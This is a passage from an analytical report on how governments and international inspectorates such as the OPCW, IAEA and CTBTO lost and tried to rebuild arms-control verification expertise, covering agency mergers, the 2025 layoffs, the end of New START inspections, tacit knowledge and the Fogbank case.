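The OPCW's management still considers the limit harmful. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes continuing difficulty in keeping the right balance of technical specialities, planning succession and passing on knowledge. It also reports that rehired inspectors have had a "noticeable positive impact" on the organisation's work. Managers who want more freedom to hire are not neutral judges, but the member states' repeated renewals suggest that many of those states agree with them.

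The treaty lets a state that suspects another of cheating demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site there. No state has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997, so OPCW inspectors can learn the task only from exercises and related investigations. Experience matters a great deal for this task, but the people who led the most difficult investigations leave when they reach their tenure limit. In the year to mid-2025, the OPCW held training with real chemical warfare agents in Slovakia and Serbia and practised setting up a field laboratory in the Czech Republic. Britain sponsored a negotiation course for 18 inspectors.

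Eleven new inspectors completed their initial training in that period. If that is a typical year's intake and every inspector stays seven years, the formula gives an inspectorate of about 77, but one year's intake is weak evidence of the inspectorate's actual size.

The OPCW's recruitment also depends on money that often arrives late. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) approved spending of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 industry inspections, rising to 241 in 2027. Its member states said they expected it to have "an adequate number of inspectors", but noted that 32 states were behind on their contributions.

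### The test-ban organisation

During the OPCW's talks on tenure, several delegations pointed to the IAEA and the test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna. Like the OPCW, both are non-career organisations, and the OPCW noted in its 2023 decision that comparable bodies apply their limits more flexibly. The IAEA's average stay of about nine years suggests that an organisation can keep many people for a long time without promising anyone a career.

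The test-ban organisation needs permanent analysts and engineers for its monitoring network, which already operates. It also needs inspectors, but they cannot carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. A team of up to 40 people could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, listening for aftershocks, sampling the air and soil for radioactive gases, and perhaps drilling.

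A permanent team of 40 such specialists would have very little to do. The treaty therefore lets states nominate inspectors, who can keep their jobs and train occasionally for inspections. This costs much less than a standing inspectorate and keeps people in practice in their specialities. But the organisation depends on their employers to release them at short notice, perhaps after years without being called on.

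### The Iraq inspections

In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and remove them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. These imposed inspections were the first of their kind, so UNSCOM had no template to follow and no formal programme for training inspectors.

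The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) assembled teams of scientists, computer experts, soldiers, diplomats and linguists from many countries. Nuclear, chemical, biological and missile specialists met at a base in Bahrain and planned inspections together. Policy officials sometimes went into Iraq with them, then returned to their capitals to study the reports and help draft UN statements. The American missile inspectors had mostly checked objects against an agreed list. Iraq's declarations were often false, and the teams had to work out what was missing. A mixed team was well suited to this because an account of a factory might make sense to a chemist but conflict with the factory's purchasing records or with what a missile engineer had seen elsewhere.

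The teams uncovered weapons programmes that Iraq had hidden for years. They also trained a generation of inspectors, because junior members learned by working beside senior ones. Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had worked for UNSCOM, led the UN's investigation of chemical weapons use in Syria in 2013.

The Security Council closed the Iraq inspection operation in 2007. Nuclear and chemical inspectors could apply to the IAEA and the OPCW, but biological weapons and missile inspectors had fewer places to take their skills because no permanent international inspectorate existed for their fields.

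### Experts on loan

UNSCOM relied heavily on secondment, in which governments temporarily lent it specialists and usually kept paying them. This gave it people it could not have recruited quickly. But the specialists then had two employers, and Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The reports damaged the commission's standing even with governments that wanted Iraq disarmed. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM at the end of that year, employed its inspectors under UN contracts.

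The IAEA leaves most of its research to member states and also borrows staff from them. Sixteen states have agreements to supply junior professionals, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025. States also provide "cost-free experts", who work for the agency but are paid by their governments. Many of the Los Alamos scientists in Vienna are cost-free experts.

These arrangements give rich states more influence, because the states that can afford to lend people can also choose which specialities to support. Divided loyalty is probably less dangerous in someone designing a radiation detector in Vienna than in someone visiting a secret site, since other people can test the detector. The IAEA's director general appoints inspectors, the Board of Governors approves them, and each state then has to accept the individuals who will inspect it. These steps make it harder to send in a spy, but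 a state could also use the last one to keep out an inspector who knows too much.

The agency had 280 consultants in June 2025. It engages them as individuals, not as representatives of a company or institution, and has tightened the conflict-of-interest terms in their contracts, though such rules cannot change where a consultant hopes to work next.

### Finland's chemical weapons institute

A state can also support an inspectorate by keeping specialists at home. Finland began a research project on detecting chemical weapons in 1973, two decades before the treaty banning them was ready to sign. In 1994 the project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, in the chemistry department of the University of Helsinki, with funding from the foreign ministry. Its chemists look for traces of chemical weapons, their ingredients and their breakdown products.

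The institute has several jobs that keep these skills in use. It prepares Finland's declarations under the treaty and escorts OPCW inspectors around Finnish chemical plants, so its staff see inspections from the inspected country's side. It also teaches chemists from developing countries. Since 1998 it has been one of the OPCW's designated laboratories for analysing samples from inspections and investigations. The OPCW updates its list of these laboratories after each round of proficiency tests, which gives the institute a regular outside check on its work even in years when no one uses chemical weapons.

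Like the British seismologists at Blacknest, the Finnish chemists have had decades of government support for one narrow subject. Finland probably could not have achieved as much by sending people to work at the OPCW in The Hague, where each would have had to leave after seven years. In 2010, one of the OPCW's 326 professional staff was Finnish.

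## What expertise did governments lose after the Cold War?

After the Cold War, the United States lost arms control expertise in three ways. It closed or merged organisations that employed specialists. Many experienced people retired, and the government dismissed others. Nuclear tests and inspections also stopped, so the people who stayed got less practice. The data are fairly good for weapons scientists and diplomats in general, but poor for the smaller group who worked on verification. Where the order of events is clear, political demand for arms control mostly fell before the specialists left.

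### Two agencies disappear

The On-Site Inspection Agency had more than 840 staff at the end of 1996. In October 1998 the Defense Department merged it with other offices to form the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American inspectors kept working under the new name, so the government probably lost little expertise through the merger itself. Inspectors also became harder to count, because the larger agency's headcount includes many people who do other work, such as studying the effects of nuclear weapons.

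The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had lost the missile inspections to the Pentagon a decade earlier, closed on 1 April 1999, when the State Department absorbed it. According to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999), it had 250 employees, up from 188 when the Pentagon was planning the missile inspectorate. Its director, John Holum, spoke of "considerable unhappiness" about the merger but also of strong support for making it work. ADST's *ACDA USIA merger into State end of an era* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' oral histories, describes T-shirts that some employees had printed, which showed an ocean liner with the agency's initials sinking into a sea marked "State Department". Dean Rust, a career official, recalls in the collection that the Clinton administration had resisted the merger from 1993 until the White House agreed to it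 in a political deal in 1997.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had been losing influence for years. The State Department's inspector general concluded in 1992 that the agency had "lost ground to other agencies". Tierney (1995) quoted this finding in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and argued that the big treaties were already signed and that other departments could carry them out. The finding should be treated with some caution because the inspector general worked for the department that stood to inherit the agency's functions, but the Pentagon's easy victory over the agency in 1988 also suggests that its influence was weak.

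Congress soon worried that the State Department would neglect verification, and in 2000 the Bureau of Verification and Compliance split off from the new arms control bureau. Holum had high hopes for the merger, but after the 2013 deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons, he asked in the Arms Control Association's *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* why the United States was degrading its ability to design and negotiate such agreements.

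### The State Department merger of 2005

By 2004 the State Department had separate bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation and verification, and its inspector general thought they were badly organised. The nonproliferation staff had too much to do, while some of the arms control staff were embarrassed by how little they had. The department merged those two bureaus in 2005 and gave some of the arms control work to the verification bureau. The undersecretary in charge wanted to move people from old problems, such as nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union, to newer ones, such as terrorists seeking nuclear weapons.

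Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined the results. The table below comes from GAO's *Key Transformation Practices Could Have Helped in Restructuring Arms Control* (2009), except for the row on filled posts, which is calculated from GAO's figures.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| All positions in the bureaus, 2004 and 2008 | 440 | 434 |
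| Positions in the verification bureau, 2004 and 2008 | 126 | 143 |
| Permanent posts with someone in them, 2004 and 2008 | About 322 | About 286 |
| Staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia | 22 | 4 |
| Staff working on multilateral arms control | 28 | 18 |

The total number of positions fell by only 1%, but more of them were empty. In 2004 the bureaus had 313 permanent civil service posts, of which 10% were vacant, and 40 diplomats in post. In 2008 they had 307 civil service posts, of which 17% were vacant, and 31 diplomats. The number of permanent staff therefore changed from

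$$313 \times 0.90 + 40 \approx 322$$

to

$$307 \times 0.83 + 31 \approx 286,$$

a fall of about 11%. The merger was not the only cause, because the department was also sending diplomats to fill posts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The losses were uneven. The office that oversaw American policy on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost nine of its 14 staff, and officials told GAO that it could no longer properly follow the IAEA's programme of technical aid to member states. The verification bureau, which Congress had demanded as a condition of accepting the merger, grew, but mainly because it took over offices from the arms control bureau.

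The way the department handled the merger made people more likely to leave. A panel of four political appointees, with no career officials, ran it at first in near secrecy. Employees had to say which jobs they wanted before anyone had written the job descriptions. Eleven employees complained in writing that the panel had passed over experienced officials when it chose acting office directors. In the following year, 12% of the new bureau's full-time civil servants left, compared with a departmental average of about 8%. A U.S. Senate subcommittee that held a hearing on the bureaus in 2008 blamed both the reorganisation and a hostile political environment for the loss of well-qualified staff.

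Ambitious diplomats also had little reason to join the nonproliferation bureau. In 2004 and 2005, about 12% of the diplomats there were promoted each year, compared with 40% in the regional bureaus. Only two in the merged bureau were promoted between 2006 and 2008.

A senior official who had helped with the merger cited a staffing cut as an example of the merger's success: the number of people working on Russian arms talks had fallen from 22 to four. The cut may well have been efficient at the time, since the US government had little interest in a new treaty with Russia. But in 2009 a new administration opened the talks that produced New START.

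### Retirement at the weapons laboratories

The end of nuclear testing in 1992 took away much of the weapons laboratories' work. A congressional commission led by a retired admiral, H. G. Chiles, found that the eight weapons sites, including the laboratories and production plants, had cut their workforce by about 23% since 1993 (Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise, 1999). They did this mostly by hiring few people and paying older employees to retire early. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee hired 60 people for weapons work and lost more than 1,200.

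This method of cutting staff was kinder than mass dismissal but left a gap between generations. More than 60% of the bomb designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65, and a new designer needed at least five years of working with an experienced one to become fully independent. If the laboratories waited too long to hire, no experienced designers would be left to train the new ones. Workers also told the commission that they doubted the country's commitment to their work and feared more job cuts. These concerns gave weapons work the image of a "sunset industry" and made recruitment harder.

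The commission still concluded that the programme was "not in crisis", and hiring had already resumed. Six years later, GAO's *Contractors' Strategies to Recruit and Retain a Critically Skilled Workforce* (2005) judged the laboratories' and plants' recruitment and retention efforts generally effective, although about 37% of the 10,200 workers with critical skills were over 51.

In 2012, Thomas D'Agostino, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), warned that the number of government scientists with weapons-test experience was down to the low or middle teens, and that all of them would retire within about five years (Brannen, 2012, *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*). But his definition, which The Daily Signal quoted, covered only people who had been "a key hand in the design" of a warhead still in service and responsible for that design when it was tested. It left out the many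 people who had drilled the holes, run the instruments or analysed the debris. D'Agostino also said he was "supremely confident" that the United States did not need to test again.

The retirement of weapons designers affects verification only indirectly, because verification was not their job. It would matter most if a government again had to measure a foreign explosion from close by. Analysts needed experience of earlier tests to interpret close-range CORRTEX readings, and nobody in the United States has gained that experience since 1992.

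### Radiochemists and safeguards specialists

The weapons skill closest to verification is radiochemistry. After an American test, radiochemists collected debris, separated its elements chemically and measured the radioactive isotopes in each to determine how well the bomb had worked. An analyst who studies debris from a suspected foreign test uses almost the same methods. The analyst has to know which isotopes a nuclear explosion creates, in what proportions, how fast they decay and how easily each escapes from the ground.

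In a 2012 study, the National Academies found that only about 20 nuclear chemists still worked in the weapons programme, far fewer than before 1992. Funding for basic research had fallen along with funding for tests. Many of the most skilled people retired without passing on much of what they knew, partly because there were no new tests on which to teach it. Others moved into work on the environment, materials or nonproliferation. Radiochemists who left the weapons programme to study ways of detecting foreign tests added to the expertise available for verification, but nobody seems to have counted how many made that move.

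The people who develop safeguards were also aging. A survey found 250 international safeguards specialists at nine Energy Department laboratories in 2009, of whom 41% were at least 55 and fewer than 20% were 44 or younger. Most had no formal training in safeguards. In the smaller field of nuclear forensics, which traces the origin of smuggled material or a bomb, the laboratories had 35 to 50 scientists in 2008. The American Physical Society's *Panel Calls for More Nuclear Forensics Specialists, Improved Databases* (2008) projected that up to half of them would retire within 10 to 15 years.

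These are forecasts of retirement, often from groups that wanted more money for training. They do not show that the skills disappeared, because a laboratory that expects to lose half its specialists can hire and train others. Los Alamos seems to have done so in safeguards, where the IAEA and nuclear plants kept its specialists in work. Radiochemists who specialised in test debris had no comparable source of work.

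### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of recently hired or recently promoted federal employees, including some at the NNSA. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025) reported that officials put the number at the NNSA in the hundreds, while the Energy Department said it was fewer than 50, mostly in clerical jobs. A week later, the NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it had sent 177 dismissal notices and withdrawn 150 of them. Those 150 employees were back at work, and the other 27 dismissals stood.

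The 27 jobs listed in the letter include program analysts, a budget analyst, two press officers and two engineers. None was in the agency's nonproliferation office, which pays for most verification research. In March a federal judge held such dismissals unlawful, and the Energy Department withdrew them department-wide (Trznadel (2025), in *Rescission of Notification of Termination During Probationary/Trial Period*), presumably including these 27. The episode therefore did very little direct harm to verification. The scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were not involved, because contractors employ them.

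Voluntary departures may have mattered more. By 20 February, 153 NNSA employees had asked to join a programme that paid federal staff to resign. The agency could not refuse individual requests, but it could have whole categories of jobs exempted. It had secured exemptions for 503 posts: 374 agents who guard nuclear shipments, 122 people in the naval reactor programme and seven leaders of nuclear emergency teams. Nonproliferation staff had no exemption. The letter does not break down the 153 requests by office, so some may have come from people who managed verification research.

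The State Department's cuts affected arms control more directly. On 11 July 2025 it began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 diplomats, and Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025) put total departures, including voluntary ones, at nearly 3,000. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* reported that the department eliminated its whole Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. Mark Goodman, a scientist who had retired from the department that February after 30 years in nuclear policy, also listed among the losses an office that had coordinated policy on Iran and North Korea. In The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), he argued that the worst damage was to the generation he had been training to take over.

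The choice of offices to cut looks somewhat arbitrary. One dismissed official told The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the cuts had hit an office working to keep weapons materials from terrorists and Iran, while equivalent offices in the same bureau kept all their staff, including those still on probation. The department was also planning to merge its two remaining arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary who took charge of the reorganised bureaus, told senators that the changes made the work more efficient and focused it on core national security (DiNanno (2026)).

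The number of dismissed staff who worked on verification is unknown. In September 2025, Representative John Garamendi and seven other members of Congress wrote to the department, citing reports that it had lost senior experts and posts in nuclear testing and verification. They asked for each dismissed person's specialism and length of service, and whether the department would rehire any of them. There is no public sign that it has rehired any of them. The NNSA, by contrast, took back 85% of its dismissed staff within about a week.

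### The end of inspections

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In November 2022, Lewis and Stein (2022) were still discussing how inspectors could visit missile bases under pandemic rules and during the war in Ukraine, in the arms control podcast *New New START or New Finish?* Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. When New START expired in February 2026, neither side had inspected the other's long-range nuclear forces for almost six years.

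An inspectorate can lose its experience during such a gap without dismissing anyone. Suppose that people stay for $T$ years and join at a steady rate. After $g$ years without an inspection, the share of staff who were there when inspections last took place is

$$\frac{T-g}{T}.$$

By December 2026 the gap in inspections was about 6.7 years. If inspectors stay for 20 years, about two-thirds of them would have joined in time for a real inspection, compared with about one-third if they stay for ten years and only about 4% if they stay for seven. Military officers often change posts about every three years, so an office that relied on them would have had no one left with inspection experience by 2023, although it could call some back. The real figures are not public. The calculation also sets a low bar for experience, because it counts someone who went on one inspection in 2019 as experienced.

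Russian inspectors lost the same practice over the same period, since the inspections were reciprocal. There is little other evidence about Russia, and staffing figures are hard to find. Britain was not a party to New START. Its seismologists at Blacknest have kept working through all of these changes, which is mildly encouraging, but they are one small group in one speciality, so they are weak evidence of how Britain's other verifiers have fared.

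After New START expired, the two sides reportedly made a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Inspectors have no work to do under an informal promise like this.

### Hiring in the 2020s

The weapons laboratories shrank for a time, but they hired thousands of people in the 2020s. The quality of the staff seems good too. A National Academies committee rated systems engineering at the laboratories very highly and was encouraged by the enthusiasm of younger scientists and engineers. These facts are evidence against the claim that the United States has lost its nuclear expertise.

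Keeping the new people has been harder. Sandia's director said that a disproportionate share of those who left did so after three to seven years. If the Chiles commission was right that a weapons designer needs at least five years to become independent, the laboratory pays for most of a designer's training and then gets little experienced work in return. Other specialities may take less time to learn, but a laboratory that loses people at this stage can grow and still have too few with ten or 15 years of experience.

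Most of the growth was also for weapons. The NNSA said its federal staff had grown because it had gone from modernising one type of weapon to seven. Los Alamos spends most of its budget on weapons, and the president's 2027 budget request would give it more for weapons and less for nonproliferation. Some of the new hires could move into verification later, as radiochemists did after 1992, but only if someone funds the work.

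Some verification skills quite likely declined while total staffing rose, though nobody has published a count that would settle the question. The evidence of decline is strongest for on-site inspection of missiles and bombers, which stopped altogether, and for the analysis of fresh test debris. It is fairly strong for multilateral nuclear diplomacy at the State Department. Measurement of nuclear material for safeguards probably did not decline much, if at all. Research funding for test-ban seismology was unstable in the 1990s, but the field still has a working global network and North Korean tests to study.

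### Did lost expertise cause the decline of arms control?

By 2026 the United States had fewer arms control specialists in government and no treaty limiting its nuclear forces or Russia's. The loss of specialists may have contributed to the lack of a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that a government needs trained people, established routines, professional relationships and "pre-negotiation capacity", and that the United States has lost all of these. Pre-negotiation capacity presumably means the ability to work out, before talks begin, what to ask for and what could be verified. The association campaigns for arms control, but many of the losses it describes are real.

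The timing mostly suggests that the decline in arms control caused the loss of expertise, rather than the other way around. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was losing influence by 1992 and closed in 1999, after the largest treaties of the period had been signed. The State Department cut its staff for Russian arms talks when it was not pursuing any. The inspectors were still able to do their job when a pandemic, and then a war, stopped them.

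New START is even better evidence that these losses were not decisive. The United States negotiated the treaty in about a year, signing it in April 2010, after the arms control agency had closed and the 2005 merger had driven out experienced people. One reason it could do so may be that people who had worked on the 1991 START treaty were still available, in or out of government. Fewer of them will be available for the next negotiation.

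People who study the treaty's collapse tend to give political explanations. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) points to the breakdown of US–Russian agreements, growing rivalry and the rise of China, which is expected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. It argues that two-country treaties no longer fit the problem. DiNanno told senators that New START was inadequate and that China had used the limits on the United States and Russia to build up its own arsenal. He was defending his government's policy, and his claim about China's motives is hard to test. But more staff at the State Department would not have removed any of these obstacles.

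Lost expertise can still make an agreement slower to reach or weaker once signed. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday", because they require very long and careful negotiation between experts (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). He was right about how much expert work such talks require, though he also had a diplomatic interest in blaming Washington for the delay. The test-ban negotiators of 1958 to 1963 lacked the seismology they needed, which gave opponents of a full ban another objection.

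By contrast, when the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to remove Syria's chemical weapons, they could use the staff and procedures that the OPCW had built up over 16 years. Holum thought this made a very hard job much simpler. The expertise let inspectors start work within weeks, though it did not produce the political agreement, which followed a chemical attack and an American threat of force.

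## Why is lost expertise hard to replace, and what helps?

A government that loses its specialists usually keeps their reports, manuals and data, but newcomers often can't do the same work from these alone because the specialists never wrote down part of their skill. The best evidence comes from people who built nuclear weapons, and it applies only partly to people who verify limits on those weapons. Governments have tried to pass on such skills through courses, mentoring and practice exercises, but there is little evidence on whether the people they trained stayed in the field.

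### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice and contact with skilled people that documents do not fully convey. A 1995 study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, later included in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, examines its role in nuclear weapons design. They argue that written knowledge is very hard to lose once widely copied, but tacit knowledge fades without practice and can disappear if the last people who have it retire before teaching anyone. Their successors then have to work it out again, which may be no easier than the first time. After a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, nuclear weapons could in this sense be "uninvented".

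The two researchers interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1980s the physics was well established, and designers used computer programs of up to a million lines. But they said the programs still left out major pieces of physics. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it. To decide which parts of a calculation to trust, they relied on judgement built up over years of comparing predictions with tests. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic".

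New nuclear weapons designers learned by taking their results to senior designers for criticism. Someone with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The Chiles commission later gave a similar minimum. One interviewee thought the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another said about 70.

Factory workers had tacit knowledge too. For one warhead, they had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it. The plant tried several instruments for judging when the surface was clean, but none worked as well as a person watching for it to turn shiny and then slightly hazy.

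MacKenzie and Spinardi also describe how the Soviet Union and Britain set out to copy the American plutonium bomb after the war. The Soviet team had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos but took five years. The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's parts, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. In 1944, British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone.

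### Objections to the study

The designers told the interviewers that only experienced people with access to nuclear tests could be trusted with the bomb. This claim served their interests, because a test ban threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, which is partly why they turned to the historical record.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether bomb design is a craft that only insiders can teach. Every country that followed the United States appears to have succeeded with its first nuclear test, which is hard to explain if they needed insiders to teach them. Britain and the Soviet Union progressed slowly partly because both had to build an industry to make plutonium, and in Britain other organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff.

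The example of modern American warheads may also overstate the need for judgement, because they are so small and efficient that minor flaws could ruin them, whereas a cruder bomb tolerates more error. A new team could bring skills from related work, such as designing reactors or armour-piercing explosives, and would know from the start that the task was possible.

These objections leave a weaker but still important claim. Good records save less work than an outsider would expect, but capable people from related fields can relearn much of what is missing. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with the loss of materials and institutions, as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

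### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant.

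The NNSA recognised the risk and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant at Y-12 in Tennessee by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant. The agency would also consider an easier substitute.

All three parts went wrong. The new plant opened about a year late, after a dispute over safety rules that the manager of the W76 programme had no authority to settle. It was the first new manufacturing plant at Y-12 in 30 years, so people were out of practice at building plants as well as making Fogbank. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then lost its funding to other warheads until 2004. The NNSA dropped the substitute early, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do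 it again" was often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue across its laboratories and plants, but still missed its September deadline. The first refurbished warhead came a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went to fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for work on a substitute, and $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

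Los Alamos later traced the trouble to the loss of an essential impurity. The original process had left it in one of the ingredients, but the modern plant removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing all of them before they retired might not have helped. A stored sample of the old ingredient might have been more useful.

The NNSA disputed part of GAO's account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied forgetting the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the new plant harder to set up. It had been making the material successfully since spring 2008. The Center, which supports arms control, argued that GAO had documented terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise.

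Management probably explains most of the delay, since the new plant and the first warhead were each about a year late. But the NNSA needed two years to relearn the skill only because it had lost the people and the plant. The case suggests that a rich organisation can recover a lost skill in a few years if it leaves enough time and protects the budget for practice. GAO recommended more realistic schedules for this and later warheads, but eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented and said the problem persisted.

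### From making weapons to verifying limits on them

Some verification work depends on the same kind of judgement. The inspectors at Yongbyon felt uneasy because they had seen normal reprocessing plants, and analysts using CORRTEX had to know which few milliseconds of a recording to use. A written procedure would help a newcomer with either task, but probably not enough.

Other verification work needs much less of this expertise. The first American missile inspectors mostly counted and measured objects on a list. Verifiers also have to recognise something rather than make it, so they don't have to get every step of a production process right. Trainers can also test many of the skills easily. An instructor at Los Alamos knows how much plutonium is in a can, and so sees immediately whether a student has measured it correctly.

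A bomb designer who made a serious mistake would usually find out when the bomb failed, but an inspector who misses a violation may never hear about it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees remembered that during the pause in American nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, as some senior staff left, the younger designers came to trust their computer programs more. When testing resumed, the laboratories learned that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their warheads. Going without practice had made people more confident. Inspectors who train for years on the same exercises could also become overconfident, and they might have no test to correct them.

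### The laboratories' study of their own knowledge

In 2017 four US national laboratories studied how to retain safeguards expertise. *Safeguards Knowledge Management & Retention at U.S. National Laboratories* (Haddal, Jones and colleagues) reports a survey of nine laboratories, two trials of ways to identify important skills, and a workshop for 14 specialists.

They began with a forecast that 81% of the safeguards specialists working at the laboratories in 2009 would leave by 2024. In one place they apply this figure only to people aged 45 and over, but their breakdown fits the whole workforce, with 41% aged at least 55 and another 40% between 45 and 55. The forecast was probably too high, because it counted everyone over 45 as leaving within 15 years, including people who would then be only about 60.

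The technical skills they considered at risk were accounting for nuclear material, measuring it without taking samples, using seals and cameras, and designing the checks for a whole plant. They also worried about losing knowledge that is harder to list, such as whom to call, how talks with a particular country had gone, and why engineers had built an instrument the way they did. They warned that without a system for passing this knowledge on, new staff might get it only if they knew what to ask and whom to ask.

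The survey found practical reasons why people did not pass their knowledge on:

- Most laboratories had no formal process for it and gave it low priority. At one, most safeguards staff worked alone and did not have to file their project records.
- Sponsors rarely paid for a newcomer to work alongside the person they were replacing. One laboratory's safeguards funding had fallen 35% since 2011.
- People who retired often gave little notice and then spent their last weeks on paperwork.
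- Staff moving to another organisation had a reason to keep what they knew to themselves, because it made them more competitive. Some of those who stayed feared that they would become expendable if they taught everyone else.

One of the nine laboratories had spent decades recording interviews with its weapons engineers, but its safeguards department had no explicit goals for preserving knowledge. People in the same organisation already knew how to do it, so the main obstacles seem to have been money and priorities.

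The two trials had mixed results. Oak Ridge interviewed seven experts and ranked the skills that each job needed. Its list for a senior safeguards engineer usefully includes a deep understanding of measurement errors, but it also includes "computer skills" and the ability to accept criticism, which would fit almost any job. Los Alamos searched a database of more than 6,500 employees and 1,500 skills for people whose abilities overlapped with safeguards. It found that staff who had measured criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, had helped with new kinds of nuclear material measurement. This supports the idea that people from related fields can fill some gaps.

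Haddal and colleagues proposed a shared online archive, staff exchanges between laboratories, a network of specialists who meet regularly, and funding for mentoring. An archive could preserve negotiating histories and the reasons behind old designs. It would do less to preserve skills people learn by doing. Workshop participants also warned that specialists find such databases tedious to fill in and hard to search.

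### Courses, internships and university consortia

The NNSA started recruiting newcomers in 2008 through its Next Generation Safeguards Initiative. *FY 2008 Next Generation Safeguards Initiative International Safeguards Education and Training Pilot* (Dreicer, Anzelon and colleagues, 2008) describes the initiative's first two courses, which had 44 students.

The technical course took 28 students from 12 universities, who were already summer interns at Los Alamos or Livermore. They attended 16 lectures, then spent a week at Los Alamos measuring uranium and plutonium and working through exercises on an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Howard Menlove of Los Alamos was one of the lecturers. Most of the interns at Los Alamos also spent about three months there on a project with a mentor, which is much closer to an apprenticeship than a course alone is.

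The policy course, at the Monterey Institute in California, lasted two weeks and had 16 students. It covered safeguards law, the history of the system and how analysts judge a whole country's nuclear programme. Four students went on to two-month internships at Livermore.

These courses gave students an early look at a small field that few universities taught. Dreicer and colleagues wrote their report only weeks after the summer ended, so they could report the number of students and their opinions but not how many would make a career in safeguards. The laboratories had reason to wonder how many would stay, because a workforce study from about the same time found that employees aged 34 or younger changed jobs relatively often.

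The NNSA has also funded groups of universities to work with the laboratories over a longer period. In 2014 it awarded $25 million over five years to a consortium led by the University of Michigan for research on verification technology, and in 2019 it funded a successor on the same scale. Five years is about as long as an American doctorate takes, so these grants partly address the National Research Council's 1997 complaint about unpredictable grants. A consortium can count how many of its graduates the laboratories hire, which is a better measure than attendance, although a graduate who leaves after three years would still count as a success.

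### Pairing newcomers with veterans

If tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, the most direct remedy is to pay for experts to work alongside their successors. One suggestion in the 2017 survey was to pair specialists with younger colleagues three to five years before the specialists retire. The younger person would lead the project, and the older one would advise and help write the papers. Fellowships that bring retired negotiators together with newcomers apply the same idea, and may be especially useful because diplomats can take part in very few treaty negotiations during a career.

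The cost depends mostly on the length of the overlap. If 81% of the 250 specialists at the laboratories in 2009 left over 15 years, the average number of departures each year would be

$$\frac{250 \times 0.81}{15} \approx 13.5.$$

With a one-year overlap, the laboratories would employ about 14 extra people at any time, or 5% of the workforce. With a five-year overlap, which a weapons designer needs, they would employ nearly 70 extra people, or 27%. The shorter overlap looks affordable for most posts, and a laboratory could reserve the longer one for the few skills that only one or two people have.

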